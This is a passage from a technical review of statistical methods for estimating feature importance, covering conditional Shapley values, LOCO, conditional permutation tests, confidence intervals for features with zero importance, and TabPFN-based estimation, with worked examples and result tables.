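For conditional targets, the choice of formula can remove the first-order bias without a separate correction. Let $m(X_S) = E[f(X) \mid X_S]$, and let $\hat m$ be an estimate of $m$ from separate data. Replacing $m$ with $\hat m$ raises the expected squared error by exactly $E[(\hat m(X_S) - m(X_S))^2]$, the mean squared error of $\hat m$, by the earlier proof that $m$ is the best guess under squared error. The increase has no first-order term because $m$ minimizes the loss and a function is flat at its minimum. If the error of $\hat m$ shrinks faster than $n^{-1/4}$, its square is negligible compared with $n^{-1/2}$. The same identity holds with $Y$ in place of $f(X)$ and $E[Y \mid X_S]$ in place of $m$.

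In the running example, $f(x) = 2x_1 + x_3$ and the correlation between $X_1$ and $X_2$ is 0.8. If only $X_2$ is known, then $m = 1.6x_2$, which explains 2.56 of the total variance of 5. Suppose the analyst estimates $m$ as $\hat m = 1.5x_2$. Subtracting the expected loss of $\hat m$, 2.45, from the total variance gives 2.55, which is off by 0.01. Computing the explained variance as the variance of $\hat m$ instead gives 2.25, which is off by 0.31.

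The loss formula is more accurate because it already contains the influence-function correction. For the target $E[m(X_S)^2]$, the one-step estimator averages

$$\hat m^2 + 2\hat m(f - \hat m) = f^2 - (f - \hat m)^2.$$

The left side is the plug-in term plus a correction, and the right side is the loss formula. In the example, the correction averages 0.30, which raises the estimate from 2.25 to 2.55.

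When features are dependent, the marginal expectation generally doesn't minimize the loss, so the identity fails for it. For $f = 2x_1 - x_2$ with only $X_2$ known, the marginal expectation is $-x_2$ and its expected loss is 4. The estimate $-0.9x_2$ is as close to $-x_2$ as $1.5x_2$ was to $1.6x_2$, but it lowers the loss by 0.31, to 3.69.

### Values at a single point

The binary example is also easy because half of the cases have $X_1 = 1$ exactly. If $X_1$ is a continuous feature such as floor area, the data may contain no house of exactly 300 square meters. The formula derived above would then divide the indicator for $X_1 = 300$ by a probability of zero, so the target has no influence function with finite variance.

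The analyst has to use houses within some distance $h$ of 300 square meters. About $nh$ houses qualify, up to a constant, so the noise is of size $1/\sqrt{nh}$. A larger $h$ reduces the noise but brings in houses that are less alike, which adds a bias of about $h^2$ if the target varies smoothly with floor area. Kennedy, Ma and colleagues (2015), in *Nonparametric methods for doubly robust estimation of continuous treatment effects*, prove that the total error is of the order

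$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{nh}} + h^2 + (\text{error of } \hat\mu) \times (\text{error of } \hat\pi),$$

where $\hat\pi$ now estimates the density of $X_1$ given $X_2$. Balancing the first two terms gives an error of order $n^{-2/5}$. With 100,000 observations that is 0.01, compared with 0.003 for $n^{-1/2}$.

Their estimator corrects each outcome before smoothing over floor area. It multiplies each residual by $p(x_1)/p(x_1 \mid x_2)$, the density ratio from Verdinelli and Wasserman's decorrelated score. Averaging the target over all values of $X_1$ makes the $n^{-1/2}$ rate possible again, because every observation then contributes. Scores for the whole population can therefore converge faster than scores for a single case.

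Marginal expectations don't have this problem when the prediction function $f$ is known. The analyst can set floor area to 300 square meters in every row and average the predictions, and this average converges at $n^{-1/2}$ even if no house in the data has that floor area. The conditional expectation of $f$ converges at the slower rate because it still depends on which values of the other features occur with 300 square meters.

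### Which targets are hard to estimate

Whether dependence makes the marginal or the conditional target harder to estimate depends on whether the analyst is studying a known $f$ or the unknown $\mu_0$:

| | Marginal target | Conditional target |
|---|---|---|
| Known prediction function $f$ | A plain average of $f$ over rows of data | Requires the distribution of the missing inputs given the known ones |
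| Unknown regression function $\mu_0$ | Requires $\mu_0$ at rare combinations, with density ratios to correct its errors | An ordinary regression of $Y$ on the known features |

To estimate the conditional expectation of a known $f$, the analyst can either model the distribution of the missing inputs or regress the outputs of $f$ on the known features.

For $\mu_0$, the analyst can regress $Y$ itself on the known features, because $E[\mu_0(X) \mid X_S] = E[Y \mid X_S]$. Conditional Shapley values still take many regressions, but each is a standard prediction problem. Marginal SHAP values for $\mu_0$ involve a separate density ratio for each split of the features into known and missing.

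## Estimating the importance of one feature given all the others

When the regression function is unknown, the total Sobol index is one of the easiest targets to estimate, because it requires only two ordinary regressions, one with $X_j$ and one without it. However, the usual confidence intervals can fail when a feature's true importance is zero, and analysts often want to know which features add nothing.

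### Refitting without the feature

LOCO estimates the index directly. Let $\mu_{-j}(X_{-j}) = E[Y \mid X_{-j}]$ be the regression function without feature $j$. The analyst fits $\hat\mu$ and $\hat\mu_{-j}$ on training data, then averages the difference between their squared errors over $n$ test cases:

$$\hat\psi_j = \frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\Big[\big(Y_i - \hat\mu_{-j}(X_{-j,i})\big)^2 - \big(Y_i - \hat\mu(X_i)\big)^2\Big].$$

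In *Nonparametric variable importance assessment using machine learning techniques*, Williamson, Gilbert and colleagues (2017) showed how to estimate the index efficiently and put a valid confidence interval around it. They later extended the approach to other measures of accuracy. In the general version, the importance of $X_j$ is the best accuracy any model could achieve with all the features, minus the best any model could achieve without $X_j$.

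For squared error, the influence function is

$$\varphi_j = \big(Y - \mu_{-j}(X_{-j})\big)^2 - \big(Y - \mu_0(X)\big)^2 - \psi_j.$$

LOCO needs no separate bias correction because it compares squared losses. If the errors of both fits shrink faster than $n^{-1/4}$ and $\psi_j$ is not zero, the estimate is approximately normal. Its standard error is the standard deviation of the $n$ loss differences, divided by $\sqrt n$.

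In the running example, $f(x) = 2x_1 + x_3$ and the correlation between $X_1$ and $X_2$ is 0.8. If the noise is Gaussian with variance 1, the loss differences for $X_1$ have mean 1.44 and standard deviation 3.15. With 1,000 test cases the standard error is 0.10, so an estimate of 1.44 would have a 95% interval from about 1.24 to 1.64.

Some analysts prefer to report importance as a share of the outcome's variance. Dette and Han (2026), in *Efficient estimation of measures of functional dependence*, estimate the share that a set of features explains, using cross-fitting and an influence-function correction. Subtracting the share explained by $X_{-j}$ from the share explained by all the features gives the total Sobol index on that scale. For $X_1$ this is $5/6 - 3.56/6 = 0.24$.

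For given fits, the expected value of the LOCO estimate is

$$\psi_j + E\big[(\hat\mu_{-j} - \mu_{-j})^2\big] - E\big[(\hat\mu - \mu_0)^2\big].$$

Reyero Lobo and colleagues stress that there is no reason to expect the two errors to cancel. The models have different inputs, and the analyst trains them separately. Even two training runs of the same neural network on the same data can produce different errors.

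### Redrawing the feature instead

Chamma, Engemann and Thirion (2023), in *Statistically Valid Variable Importance Assessment through Conditional Permutations*, avoid fitting a second model of $Y$. They fit $\hat\mu$ once. For each feature $X_j$, they then fit a model that predicts $X_j$ from the other features, shuffle its residuals across rows, and add them back to its predictions. The new column keeps the relation between $X_j$ and the other features but removes any further connection with $Y$. The score is the rise in loss when $\hat\mu$ uses this column in place of $X_j$.

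For example, a row with $x_1 = x_2 = 1$ has a predicted $X_1$ of 0.8 and a residual of 0.2. If the shuffle replaces that residual with −0.5 from another row, the new $X_1$ is $0.8 - 0.5 = 0.3$.

The method samples correctly if the residuals have the same distribution whatever the values of the other features, as they do for Gaussian data. This condition fails for a yes-or-no feature, which can only be 0 or 1. A case with a predicted value of 0.9 could receive a residual of 0.7, giving an impossible value of 1.6. The analyst then needs another way to sample the feature, and most of Reyero Lobo and colleagues' theory applies to any sampling method.

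Redrawing is attractive when the features have simpler relationships with one another than with the outcome. A lasso may predict $X_j$ well even if predicting $Y$ requires a large ensemble. Redrawing then spares the analyst from refitting the ensemble for every feature. Data on the features also often cost less to collect than data on outcomes.

With predictions averaged over $n_{\text{cal}}$ redrawn values per case, the score is $1 + 1/n_{\text{cal}}$ times the total Sobol index, because the redrawn values add their own variation. The prediction with the real value differs from $\mu_{-j}$ by an amount with mean square $\psi_j$, and the average over the draws differs from $\mu_{-j}$ by an independent amount with mean square $\psi_j/n_{\text{cal}}$. The rise in loss is the sum of these two mean squares. Reyero Lobo and colleagues divide the score by $1 + 1/n_{\text{cal}}$, which halves it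 when there is only one draw, and call the corrected estimator Sobol-CPI.

### Errors for a feature that adds nothing

Now suppose that $X_j$ has no importance. Let $\tilde X$ be a row in which $X_j$ comes from its true distribution given the other features, and let $\hat X$ be the same row with the value that the estimated distribution gives. For given fits, Reyero Lobo and colleagues show that the expected value of the halved one-draw score is

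$$\tfrac12 E\big[(\hat\mu(\tilde X) - \hat\mu(\hat X))^2\big] + E\big[(\mu_0(\tilde X) - \hat\mu(\tilde X))(\hat\mu(\tilde X) - \hat\mu(\hat X))\big].$$

Both terms contain $\hat\mu(\tilde X) - \hat\mu(\hat X)$, the change in the prediction caused by drawing $X_j$ from the wrong distribution. This difference is zero if the distribution is right or if $\hat\mu$ ignores $X_j$.

In the running example, $X_2$ adds nothing once $X_1$ is known. Suppose the fitted model is $1.9x_1 + 0.1x_2 + x_3$, and the analyst predicts $X_2$ as $0.7X_1$ instead of $0.8X_1$. The halved score is then 0.0003 on average. If the model refitted without $X_2$ is $1.9x_1 + x_3$, LOCO gives 0.006, 20 times as large.

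Reyero Lobo and colleagues prove that with Gaussian features and a linear model, the average bias for such a feature shrinks at the rate $1/n^2$ for conditional permutation and $1/n$ for LOCO, where $n$ is now the number of training cases. With ordinary least squares, $p$ features, noise variance $\sigma^2$ and separate training samples for the two regressions in conditional permutation, the exact values are

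$$\text{LOCO: } -\frac{\sigma^2(n-1)}{(n-p)(n-p-1)}, \qquad \text{permutation, halved: } \frac{\sigma^2(p-1)}{(n-p)(n-p-1)}.$$

(The paper's expression for LOCO has different constants because of slips in the algebra, but the rate is right.) With 20 features and noise variance 1, the biases are:

| Training cases | LOCO | Conditional permutation, halved |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | −0.056 | 0.022 |
| 500 | −0.0022 | 0.00008 |
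| 5,000 | −0.0002 | 0.0000008 |

The advantage depends on having many more cases than features. With 100 features and 200 cases, conditional permutation only halves the size of the bias. The $1/n^2$ rate also describes an average over training samples. For a single pair of fits, the second term in the formula is typically of order $n^{-3/2}$, and it averages out only because its sign varies.

LOCO's bias is negative here because the full model has one more coefficient to estimate, so this bias alone doesn't cause false positives. Variability is a bigger problem. In a simulation with 20 features, 50 training cases and 1,000 runs, Reyero Lobo and colleagues found that LOCO's estimates for an unimportant feature were more spread out than those of conditional permutation, and much more so when they fitted the two LOCO models on separate samples. This is because each model's excess error averages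 about 0.65 at this sample size. Most of this error cancels when both models are fitted on the same cases, but it fluctuates independently when they are fitted on separate ones.

### What double robustness covers

Reyero Lobo and colleagues call conditional permutation doubly robust because its score for an unimportant feature goes to zero if either of two conditions holds. The first is that the estimated distribution of $X_j$ given the other features converges to the true one. The real and redrawn rows then have the same joint distribution with $Y$, so even a bad model has the same average loss on both. The second is that the fitted model's predictions eventually stop depending on $X_j$, so redrawing it doesn't change the loss, however the analyst does it.

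The condition on the model requires more than accurate prediction. A model can be accurate on real cases and still depend on an unimportant feature at combinations that rarely occur, and a bad sampler can produce such combinations. To check how common this is, Reyero Lobo and colleagues trained a range of standard models on 800 cases in which the outcome was $X_1^2$ plus noise and $X_2$ was irrelevant. Shuffling $X_2$ freely had almost no effect on most of them, but support vector regression and nearest neighbors depended slightly on $X_2$ when its correlation with $X_1$ was very high. This is encouraging, but a test with one simple function doesn't establish that the condition holds in general, and Hooker and colleagues found that random forests gave correlated features inflated scores.

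Neither condition guarantees an accurate score for a feature that matters. Suppose the fitted model is again $1.9x_1 + 0.1x_2 + x_3$, but the analyst now redraws each feature from exactly the right distribution. The table compares the scores from one draw with those from many draws, after dividing by $1 + 1/n_{\text{cal}}$.

| Version | $X_1$ (true value 1.44) | $X_2$ (true value 0) |
|---|---|---|
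| One draw | 1.368 | 0 |
| Many draws | 1.436 | −0.004 |

With one draw, a 5% error in the coefficient of $X_1$ makes its score 5% too low. Averaging over many draws nearly removes this error, because the average approximates $\mu_{-j}$, which minimizes the loss among predictions that don't use $X_j$. But the score of $X_2$ is then no longer exactly zero. Reyero Lobo and colleagues therefore recommend few draws for selecting features and many for measuring their importance. They prove that the many-draw version is as precise in large samples as any estimator can be without further assumptions. This result requires conditions like those for LOCO, except that the model of $X_j$, rather than the refitted model of $Y$, has to converge faster than $n^{-1/4}$. It also requires that the regression function not change too steeply.

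Their main nonlinear simulation had 50 Gaussian features, with a correlation of 0.6 between neighbors, $0.6^2$ between features two places apart, and so on. The outcome was $X_0X_1$ when $X_2$ was positive and $2X_3X_4$ when it was negative. They predicted $Y$ with a combination of random forests, boosted trees, a lasso and a support vector machine, but used only a lasso to predict each feature from the others. LOCO and Sobol-CPI both converged to the right value for an important feature. LOCO's estimates varied more than Sobol-CPI's for features with no importance. The design favored Sobol-CPI, since a linear model is exactly right for predicting one Gaussian feature from the others.

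### Why the normal approximation fails at zero

If $X_j$ adds nothing, then $\mu_{-j}$ and $\mu_0$ give the same predictions. The two squared errors in the influence function cancel for every observation, so $\varphi_j$ is zero everywhere. In the usual theory, the estimate's error is the average of the influence function plus a negligible remainder. Here the average is exactly zero, so the remainder is the entire error.

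For a linear function of Gaussian features, the variance of the influence function is $2\psi_j^2 + 4\psi_j\sigma^2$, so the standard error shrinks along with the importance. When $\psi_j$ falls to about $\sigma^2/n$, the standard error is of order $1/n$, no larger than the errors left out of the theory. The problem therefore also affects features with very small importance.

The consequences depend on the models. When LOCO is used with ordinary least squares, a few features, and equal numbers of training and test cases, an unimportant feature's estimate divided by its standard error approaches $N - |Z|/2$, where $N$ and $Z$ are independent standard normal variables. A one-sided test that assumes this ratio is standard normal then produces false positives about 2.5% of the time instead of the intended 5%. *Variable importance measures for heterogeneous treatment effects* (2022) likewise warns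 that standard tests are too conservative for a related index, which measures how much a feature explains differences in a treatment's effect. The paper describes finding the correct distribution at zero importance as, in general, an open problem.

More complicated cases can go wrong in the opposite direction. Chamma and colleagues gave a proof that their score, divided by its standard error, is approximately standard normal for unimportant features. Reyero Lobo and colleagues, one of whom also worked on that proof, object that it overlooks the vanishing influence function. In their simulations, unadjusted tests produced too many false positives. They also write in their paper on comparing importance measures that they know of no fully valid test based on free permutation.

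### Ways to test for zero

Williamson and colleagues proposed measuring the full model's loss on one part of the data and the restricted model's loss on another. The two averages are then independent, and each has a variance that doesn't vanish, which restores the normal approximation. However, the models are no longer compared on the same cases, where most of the noise in $Y$ would cancel.

Verdinelli and Wasserman, and separately Dai, Shen and Pan, keep the same cases but widen the interval. As Reyero Lobo and colleagues describe it, the analyst adds $c/\sqrt n$ to the usual margin, where $c$ is a constant. For an unimportant feature the estimate varies by much less than $1/\sqrt n$, so by Chebyshev's inequality the chance of a false positive goes to zero. This holds for any positive $c$, so the analyst's choice of $c$ is arbitrary.

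Reyero Lobo and colleagues replace $c/\sqrt n$ with a smaller term, $c/n^\gamma$. They conclude that any $\gamma$ below 2 is valid for conditional permutation, because the average bias in the linear Gaussian case is of order $1/n^2$. Their argument uses Markov's inequality, which limits how often a nonnegative quantity can be large if its average is small. But these estimates can be negative, so the inequality doesn't apply. They also typically fluctuate by order $1/n$, so a much smaller correction may offer little protection.

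Each method's loss of power is easiest to see for a weak feature. Suppose the feature's importance is 0.05, the noise variance is 1, there are 1,000 test cases and both regressions are perfect. The table gives the chance that a one-sided 5% test detects the feature.

| Test | Chance of detection |
|---|---|
| No adjustment | 97% |
| Separate halves of the test data | 14% |
| Margin widened by $1/\sqrt n$ | 36% |
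| Margin widened by $1/n$ | 96% |

Reyero Lobo and colleagues simulated a linear model with 100 features, a quarter of them important. A correction proportional to $1/n$ kept false positives at or below 5% for both LOCO and Sobol-CPI, but one proportional to $1/n^2$ was too small. The one-draw version of Sobol-CPI detected more of the important features than the other methods did. LOCO with separate data splits had little power and produced too many false positives unless the sample was large.

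In a test that used boosted trees on a polynomial model with 50 features, even the $1/n$ correction could fail, depending on the variance estimator. The $1/\sqrt n$ correction eliminated false positives for Sobol-CPI but lost some power, and LOCO's false positive rate remained slightly above 5%. An analyst with a nonlinear model therefore can't rely on the $1/n$ correction, even if it looks good in the table.

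Another approach avoids the normal approximation. If $Y$ doesn't depend on $X_j$ given the other features, and the analyst redraws $X_j$ from its exact conditional distribution given those features, then swapping the real and redrawn values doesn't change the data's distribution. In each row, the redrawn value is therefore as likely to lower the loss as to raise it, however poor the model. The analyst can test this with a sign test, which counts the rises and falls, or a Wilcoxon test, which also uses their sizes. Neither test needs the influence function, because both take the fitted model as given.

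The guarantee weakens when the analyst must estimate the distribution. Reyero Lobo and colleagues prove that the chance of a false positive is at most 5% plus the total variation distance between the true and estimated distributions. This distance is the largest difference between the probabilities that the two distributions assign to the same event. Small errors add up across test cases because an event can involve all of them. In the running example, predicting $X_2$ as $0.79X_1$ instead of $0.8X_1$ raises the bound to about 26% with 1,000 test cases. The actual rate can be much lower, especially if the model's predictions depend little on the feature.

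Reyero Lobo and colleagues tried the Wilcoxon test on real breast cancer data after adding an artificial feature, a noisy function of the original features that carried no further information about the diagnosis. The test identified some of the original features as important while controlling false positives for the artificial one. Tests with the $1/n$ correction identified no features as important. Nobody knows which of the original features matter, so the experiment provides better evidence about false positives than about power.

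These paired tests can also reject when the total Sobol index is zero. If $X_j$ affects the spread of $Y$ but not its average, $Y$ still depends on $X_j$, so exchanging the real and redrawn values changes the data's distribution.

Lundborg, Kim, Shah and Samworth developed the projected covariance measure, which tests only whether $X_j$ helps predict the average outcome. The analyst uses one part of the data to learn a function $\hat g(X)$ that captures what $X_j$ seems to add. The analyst then uses the other part to regress both $Y$ and $\hat g(X)$ on the remaining features and test whether the residuals from the two regressions are correlated. If $X_j$ adds nothing, the average product of the residuals should be near zero.

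Dividing that average by its standard error avoids the problem of the vanishing influence function. In the running example, $\hat g$ might be $0.1x_2$. The factor of 0.1 shrinks the residuals of $\hat g$ and the standard error equally, so it cancels. The remaining bias involves the product of the errors in the two regressions, so neither has to be very accurate if the other is. However, the result is a test, not an estimate of how important the feature is.

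Even a valid test produces false positives when an analyst repeats it for hundreds of features. *Controlling the False Discovery Rate via Model-Agnostic Importance Measures* (2026) aims to limit the share of selected features that are false discoveries and adapts Williamson and colleagues' large-sample theorem to its own importance measure.

### Repeating the correction

For features that matter, the main concern is accuracy in samples of realistic size. Wang, Zhou and Hooker (2024) argue in *Targeted Learning for Variable Importance* that a one-step correction can be unstable in small samples. Their alternative, targeted learning, adjusts the estimated distribution of the data instead of adding a correction to the final estimate.

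The analyst first estimates the regression function and the distributions of $X_j$ and $Y$ given the other features, then uses these estimates to compute the score and its influence function. Next, the analyst slightly raises or lowers the probability of each possible observation in proportion to its influence function, choosing the size of the adjustment that best fits a separate part of the data. The analyst then recomputes the influence function and repeats the adjustment until it has no further effect. The average of the influence function is then close to zero, so no correction remains to be added.

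Wang and colleagues apply this to conditional permutation because its influence function contains no density ratio, whereas shuffling a feature freely and retraining the model would introduce one. With LOCO, the obstacle is that the two models are trained separately and don't come from a single estimated distribution that the analyst could adjust.

The method was tested at five correlations from 0.1 to 0.9, with 80 simulated datasets of 1,500 cases at each. The outcome was five times the feature of interest plus noise. With random forests and support vector machines, the targeted estimator had less bias than the one-step estimator, and its intervals contained the true value more often. With additive models, the targeted estimator did worse at high correlations.

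This evidence is limited because, with 80 datasets, an interval with true coverage of 95% would show observed coverage anywhere from about 90% to 100%. The feature was also very important in every simulation, so the results don't show how well the interval works for testing whether importance is zero. Wang and colleagues repeat Hooker, Mentch and Zhou's claim that conditional permutation and LOCO have the same target, so an analyst who wants the total Sobol index has to halve their estimate and its interval.

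### Averaging models before measuring importance

All these intervals assume that the fitted models converge quickly. In *Aggregate Models, Not Explanations*, Paillard, Reyero Lobo and colleagues (2026) doubt that large neural networks and random forests converge faster than $n^{-1/4}$ when there are many features. Without that assumption, the error in a LOCO score is the difference between the two models' excess errors, plus sampling noise of order $n^{-1/2}$. If the models converge slowly, their errors dominate the sampling noise and the usual interval is too narrow.

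An analyst with several models, trained with different random seeds or on different resamples of the data, can compute an importance score for each model and average the scores, or average the models' predictions and compute one score. Averaging the scores reduces their random variation but leaves the models' average excess error unchanged. Averaging the predictions can lower the excess error, because under squared loss the error of an average prediction is never larger than the average error of the individual predictions.

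For $B$ models whose predictions have correlation $\rho$, Paillard and colleagues conclude that averaging predictions multiplies the error in a LOCO score by

$$\rho + \frac{1-\rho}{B},$$

compared with averaging scores, apart from the sampling noise. With ten models and a correlation of 0.5, the factor is 0.55. With a correlation of 0.9 it is 0.91, so averaging helps little when the models make nearly the same predictions. The factor really applies only to errors that vary from one model to the next. The proof drops the systematic errors of the full and restricted models, which averaging doesn't reduce and which need not cancel.

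For conditional permutation, the same model makes both sets of predictions, so its excess error largely cancels. The theory predicts little difference between the two ways of averaging, which matches the experimental results.

They tested LOCO on three standard nonlinear functions with 20 features, using neural networks and 512 cases, over 100 random seeds. Averaging predictions gave more accurate scores and separated relevant from irrelevant features better on all three functions. The advantage also held in a test with 100 features. Both models were flexible enough to fit these functions almost perfectly with enough data, so the experiments didn't cover the systematic errors that averaging can't fix.

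In a larger application, Paillard and colleagues predicted body mass index from blood proteins in 46,382 participants in the UK Biobank, a long-term health study. They selected 50 of 2,922 proteins and trained ten boosted-tree models with different settings. The averaged predictions explained 62% of the variance, compared with 54% for a typical single model. Both approaches gave high LOCO scores to leptin, a hormone produced by fat cells. Two proteins that help regulate insulin-like growth factors, IGFBP-1 and IGFBP-2, stood out clearly only with the averaged model. Earlier research links both proteins to insulin levels and fat mass, which makes the result plausible. But the error bars were standard deviations across five overlapping training sets, not confidence intervals, so they aren't a valid test of whether either protein's importance is zero.

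## Estimating conditional importance over all subsets of features

Conditional Shapley values, unlike the total Sobol index, require a conditional expectation for every subset of the features, or 16,384 expectations for 14 features. Most research has gone into approximating these expectations quickly and accurately, and much less into confidence intervals for the resulting scores. According to Gnasso, neither shapr nor xplainfi, two R packages for conditional scores, provides intervals with established coverage.

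### Sampling the missing features

One way to approximate $E[f(X) \mid X_S = x_S]$ for a known prediction function $f$ is to draw the features outside $S$ many times from their distribution given $X_S = x_S$, then average $f$ over the draws. The analyst has to estimate that distribution for every subset $S$, and the available methods make different assumptions about it.

The empirical method reuses rows of the training data, giving more weight to rows that resemble the case in its known features. It assumes nothing about the shape of the distribution, but when many features are known, few rows resemble the case in all of them.

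The Gaussian method assumes that the features are jointly Gaussian with mean $\mu$ and covariance matrix $\Sigma$. Given the known features, the missing ones are then also Gaussian, with mean and covariance

$$\mu_{\bar S} + B\,(x_S - \mu_S), \qquad \Sigma_{\bar S\bar S} - B\,\Sigma_{SS}\,B^\top,$$

where the matrix $B = \Sigma_{\bar S S}\Sigma_{SS}^{-1}$ contains the coefficients from a linear regression of the missing features on the known ones.

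In the running example, $f(x) = 2x_1 + x_3$ and the correlation between $X_1$ and $X_2$ is 0.8. If only $X_2$ is known, the formulas give $X_1$ a mean of $0.8x_2$ and a variance of 0.36. The method is fast because it uses the same estimate of $\mu$ and $\Sigma$ for every subset.

A copula describes how features depend on one another, separately from the distribution of each one. The Gaussian copula method replaces each value with the value of the same rank in a standard Gaussian distribution, applies the formulas above, and converts the draws back to the original scale. It can reproduce skewed features such as income, which are common in real data. It can't reproduce every kind of dependence, such as when two features move together much more closely at low values than at high ones.

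More flexible methods learn the distribution from the data. A conditional inference tree sorts the training rows into leaves by their known features, and the analyst draws the missing features from the rows in the leaf that the case falls into. Each subset of known features needs its own tree. A variational autoencoder is a neural network that learns to fill in features hidden at random, so one network can handle every subset.

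With shapr, an analyst can also use one method when few features are known and another when many are. mlr-org's *SAGE methods*, a guide to software for SAGE scores, says that the choice of sampler can change the results considerably and that there is limited guidance on how to make it.

### Regressing the predictions on the known features

The second approach regresses the model's predictions on the known features instead of modeling the distribution. This works because the conditional expectation is the best guess of $f(X)$ from $X_S$ under squared error. In the running example, regressing $f$ on $X_2$ gives a slope of about 1.6, which is all the analyst needs for that subset. One drawback is that each new model requires new regressions, whereas a sampler depends only on the features, so its draws can be reused for any number of models.

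The analyst can fit a separate regression for each subset or train one surrogate model for all of them. To train a surrogate on three features, the analyst copies each row six times, once for each subset other than the empty and full ones. Each copy has zeros in place of the missing features and three extra columns that show which features are missing. The number of copies roughly doubles with each added feature, so with many features the analyst has to train on a sample of the copies.

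Linear regressions require the least computation. The equations for every subset come from the same matrix of feature products, with the rows and columns of the missing features removed. *Fast approximate estimation of conditional Shapley values when using a linear explainer* (Aanes, 2026) combines the equations for all subsets into one large system, consisting mostly of zeros, and solves them together. This matched the accuracy of shapr's subset-by-subset calculation and reduced the computing time from hours to minutes or seconds. One example involved over two million regressions, the number needed for 21 features. However, linear regressions can be inaccurate when the conditional expectations are nonlinear.

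### One pretrained model for every subset

Neural networks can fit curved functions, but training thousands of them takes too long. In *Computing Conditional Shapley Values Using Tabular Foundation Models*, Olsen and Christensen (2026) avoid this training by using TabPFN, an existing network trained on more than 100 million synthetic datasets. TabPFN takes training rows and new cases as a single input and predicts the new outcomes without adjusting its parameters. The analyst can therefore give it different columns for each subset of features.

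They first tested it on eight Gaussian features. The correlation between neighboring features was 0, 0.3, 0.5 or 0.9, and weaker between features further apart. The outcome combined a cosine of each feature with two interactions and noise. They fitted a smooth model with interactions to 1,000 cases, then explained its predictions for 250 others. Because they knew the features' distribution, they could compute the true conditional Shapley values and measure each method's average absolute error.

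Samplers that assumed a Gaussian or similar distribution were the most accurate at every correlation. This was the easiest test for them because the features were Gaussian, and they did notably worse when Olsen and Christensen used a skewed distribution. The trees and autoencoders came next at correlations of 0 and 0.3, with TabPFN close behind at 0.3, but TabPFN was more accurate than both at 0.5 and 0.9.

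A likely reason is that the missing features act as noise in a regression. In the running example, if only $X_2$ is known, the unexplained variance of $f$ is 5 without correlation and 2.44 at a correlation of 0.8. Stronger correlation therefore makes the regression easier. Simpler regressions also improved as the correlation rose, but they couldn't capture the interactions and still did worse than TabPFN.

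By default, TabPFN averages eight predictions made from slightly different versions of the input. Using a single prediction reduced the total time from 210 to 64 seconds with no meaningful loss of accuracy. Surrogates are usually used to avoid retraining, which TabPFN doesn't need. When Olsen and Christensen used TabPFN as a surrogate by marking whole columns as missing, it worked poorly, perhaps because few tables in its training data had entire columns missing. Including examples with missing columns in the input helped, but made each prediction slower. On abalone data, the best surrogate version took about an hour and was less accurate than separate regressions, which took two minutes.

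### Results on real data

Because the true Shapley values are unknown for real data, Olsen and Christensen measured the average squared difference between $f(x)$ and the estimate of its conditional expectation, over test cases and over all subsets except the empty and full ones. Even a perfect method would have a positive error, because the features in a subset don't determine $f(x)$. This part of the error is the same for every method, so the difference between two methods' scores estimates the difference in their mean squared errors for the conditional expectation.

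The table gives the results for several methods, and lower values are better. The last three columns contain separate regressions. The TabPFN results use version 2 and eight predictions.

| Data and number of features | Model explained | Ignoring dependence | Gaussian copula | Autoencoder | Linear regressions | Random forests | TabPFN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abalone, 7 | Smooth | 8.679 | 1.223 | 1.182 | 1.684 | 1.239 | 1.135 |
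| Diabetes, 10 | Linear | 0.196 | 0.127 | 0.128 | 0.126 | 0.143 | 0.125 |
| Wine, 11 | Random forest | 0.145 | 0.107 | 0.093 | 0.146 | 0.071 | 0.144 |
| Census income, 14 | Boosted trees | 0.041 | – | 0.027 | 0.043 | 0.027 | 0.029 |

The abalone features have an average absolute correlation of 0.89, and ignoring the dependence between them increases the error more than sevenfold. The estimates that ignore dependence use the marginal expectation, which is a different target from the conditional expectation.

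TabPFN did best on the abalone and diabetes data, but on the diabetes data linear regressions came within 0.001 of it and took two seconds rather than 12 minutes. On the wine data, TabPFN was hardly better than ignoring dependence, and its error was twice that of random forests. The best TabPFN version, which had also trained on real datasets, reached only 0.129. Olsen and Christensen say in their abstract that TabPFN is only marginally worse wherever it isn't the best method, which is fair for the census data but not for the wine data.

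These results support a recommendation, repeated from an earlier comparison, to use a regression that resembles the model being explained. A random forest's predictions change in steps, and its conditional expectations may keep some of those steps, which trees can reproduce more easily than a smooth function.

TabPFN can be much faster than the other methods. With an eighth abalone feature included, it took four minutes and the autoencoder took nearly 12 hours. On the census data, TabPFN took three days and the slower tree-based method took 35. Part of the difference comes from the hardware, because TabPFN ran on a graphics processor and the other methods ran on ordinary processors.

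The error measure also weights every subset equally, whereas the Shapley formula gives each subset size the same total weight. With 14 features, 3,432 subsets have seven members and only 14 have one, so a method could do well on this measure while making large errors for small subsets. However, earlier simulations found that the measure correlated strongly with the error in the Shapley values.

### Confidence intervals when the outcome is the target

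*Efficient nonparametric statistical inference on population feature importance using Shapley values* (Williamson and Feng, 2020) defines $v(S)$ as the best accuracy that any model could achieve using only the features in $S$, and applies the Shapley formula to $v$. The resulting scores describe the regression function, and the paper builds confidence intervals for them by regressing the outcome $Y$ on subsets of the features.

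Williamson and Feng's definition is conditional, although Gnasso describes their method as closely tied to the marginal interpretation. If accuracy is the share of variance explained, the best model restricted to $S$ is $E[Y \mid X_S]$, and the scores are conditional SAGE values divided by the variance of $Y$. In the running example, if the noise has variance 1, the scores are 0.45, 0.21 and 0.17. Williamson and Feng's simulation includes a feature that is not used in the regression function but has a correlation of 0.7 with one that is. The true importance of the unused feature is 0.04, whereas a marginal target would give it zero.

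Gnasso also knows of no earlier method that combines a conditional target with valid large-sample intervals. Williamson and Feng's method does this for the regression function. An analyst could also apply it to a known $f$ by using the model's predictions in place of $Y$.

Their method uses the fact that Shapley values solve a weighted least squares problem. Suppose someone tries to predict $v(S)$ by adding up one number $\psi_j$ for each feature in $S$. With $d$ features in the full set $D$, the Shapley values minimize

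$$\sum_{S \neq \varnothing, D} \binom{d-2}{|S|-1}^{-1}\Big[v(S) - v(\varnothing) - \sum_{j \in S}\psi_j\Big]^2 \quad\text{subject to}\quad \sum_{j \in D} \psi_j = v(D) - v(\varnothing).$$

In the running example, with $v$ measured as variance explained, the solution is $(2.72, 1.28, 1)$. It predicts 2.72 for $X_1$ alone, where the true value is 4, and 2.28 for $X_2$ and $X_3$ together, where it is 3.56. No set of numbers can fit every subset, because $X_1$ and $X_2$ carry overlapping information.

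Solving the problem exactly would require fitting a regression for every subset. Williamson and Feng instead draw $m$ subsets at random, with probabilities proportional to the weights. They fit one regression for each distinct subset drawn, estimate its accuracy with cross-fitting, and solve the least squares problem over the sampled subsets.

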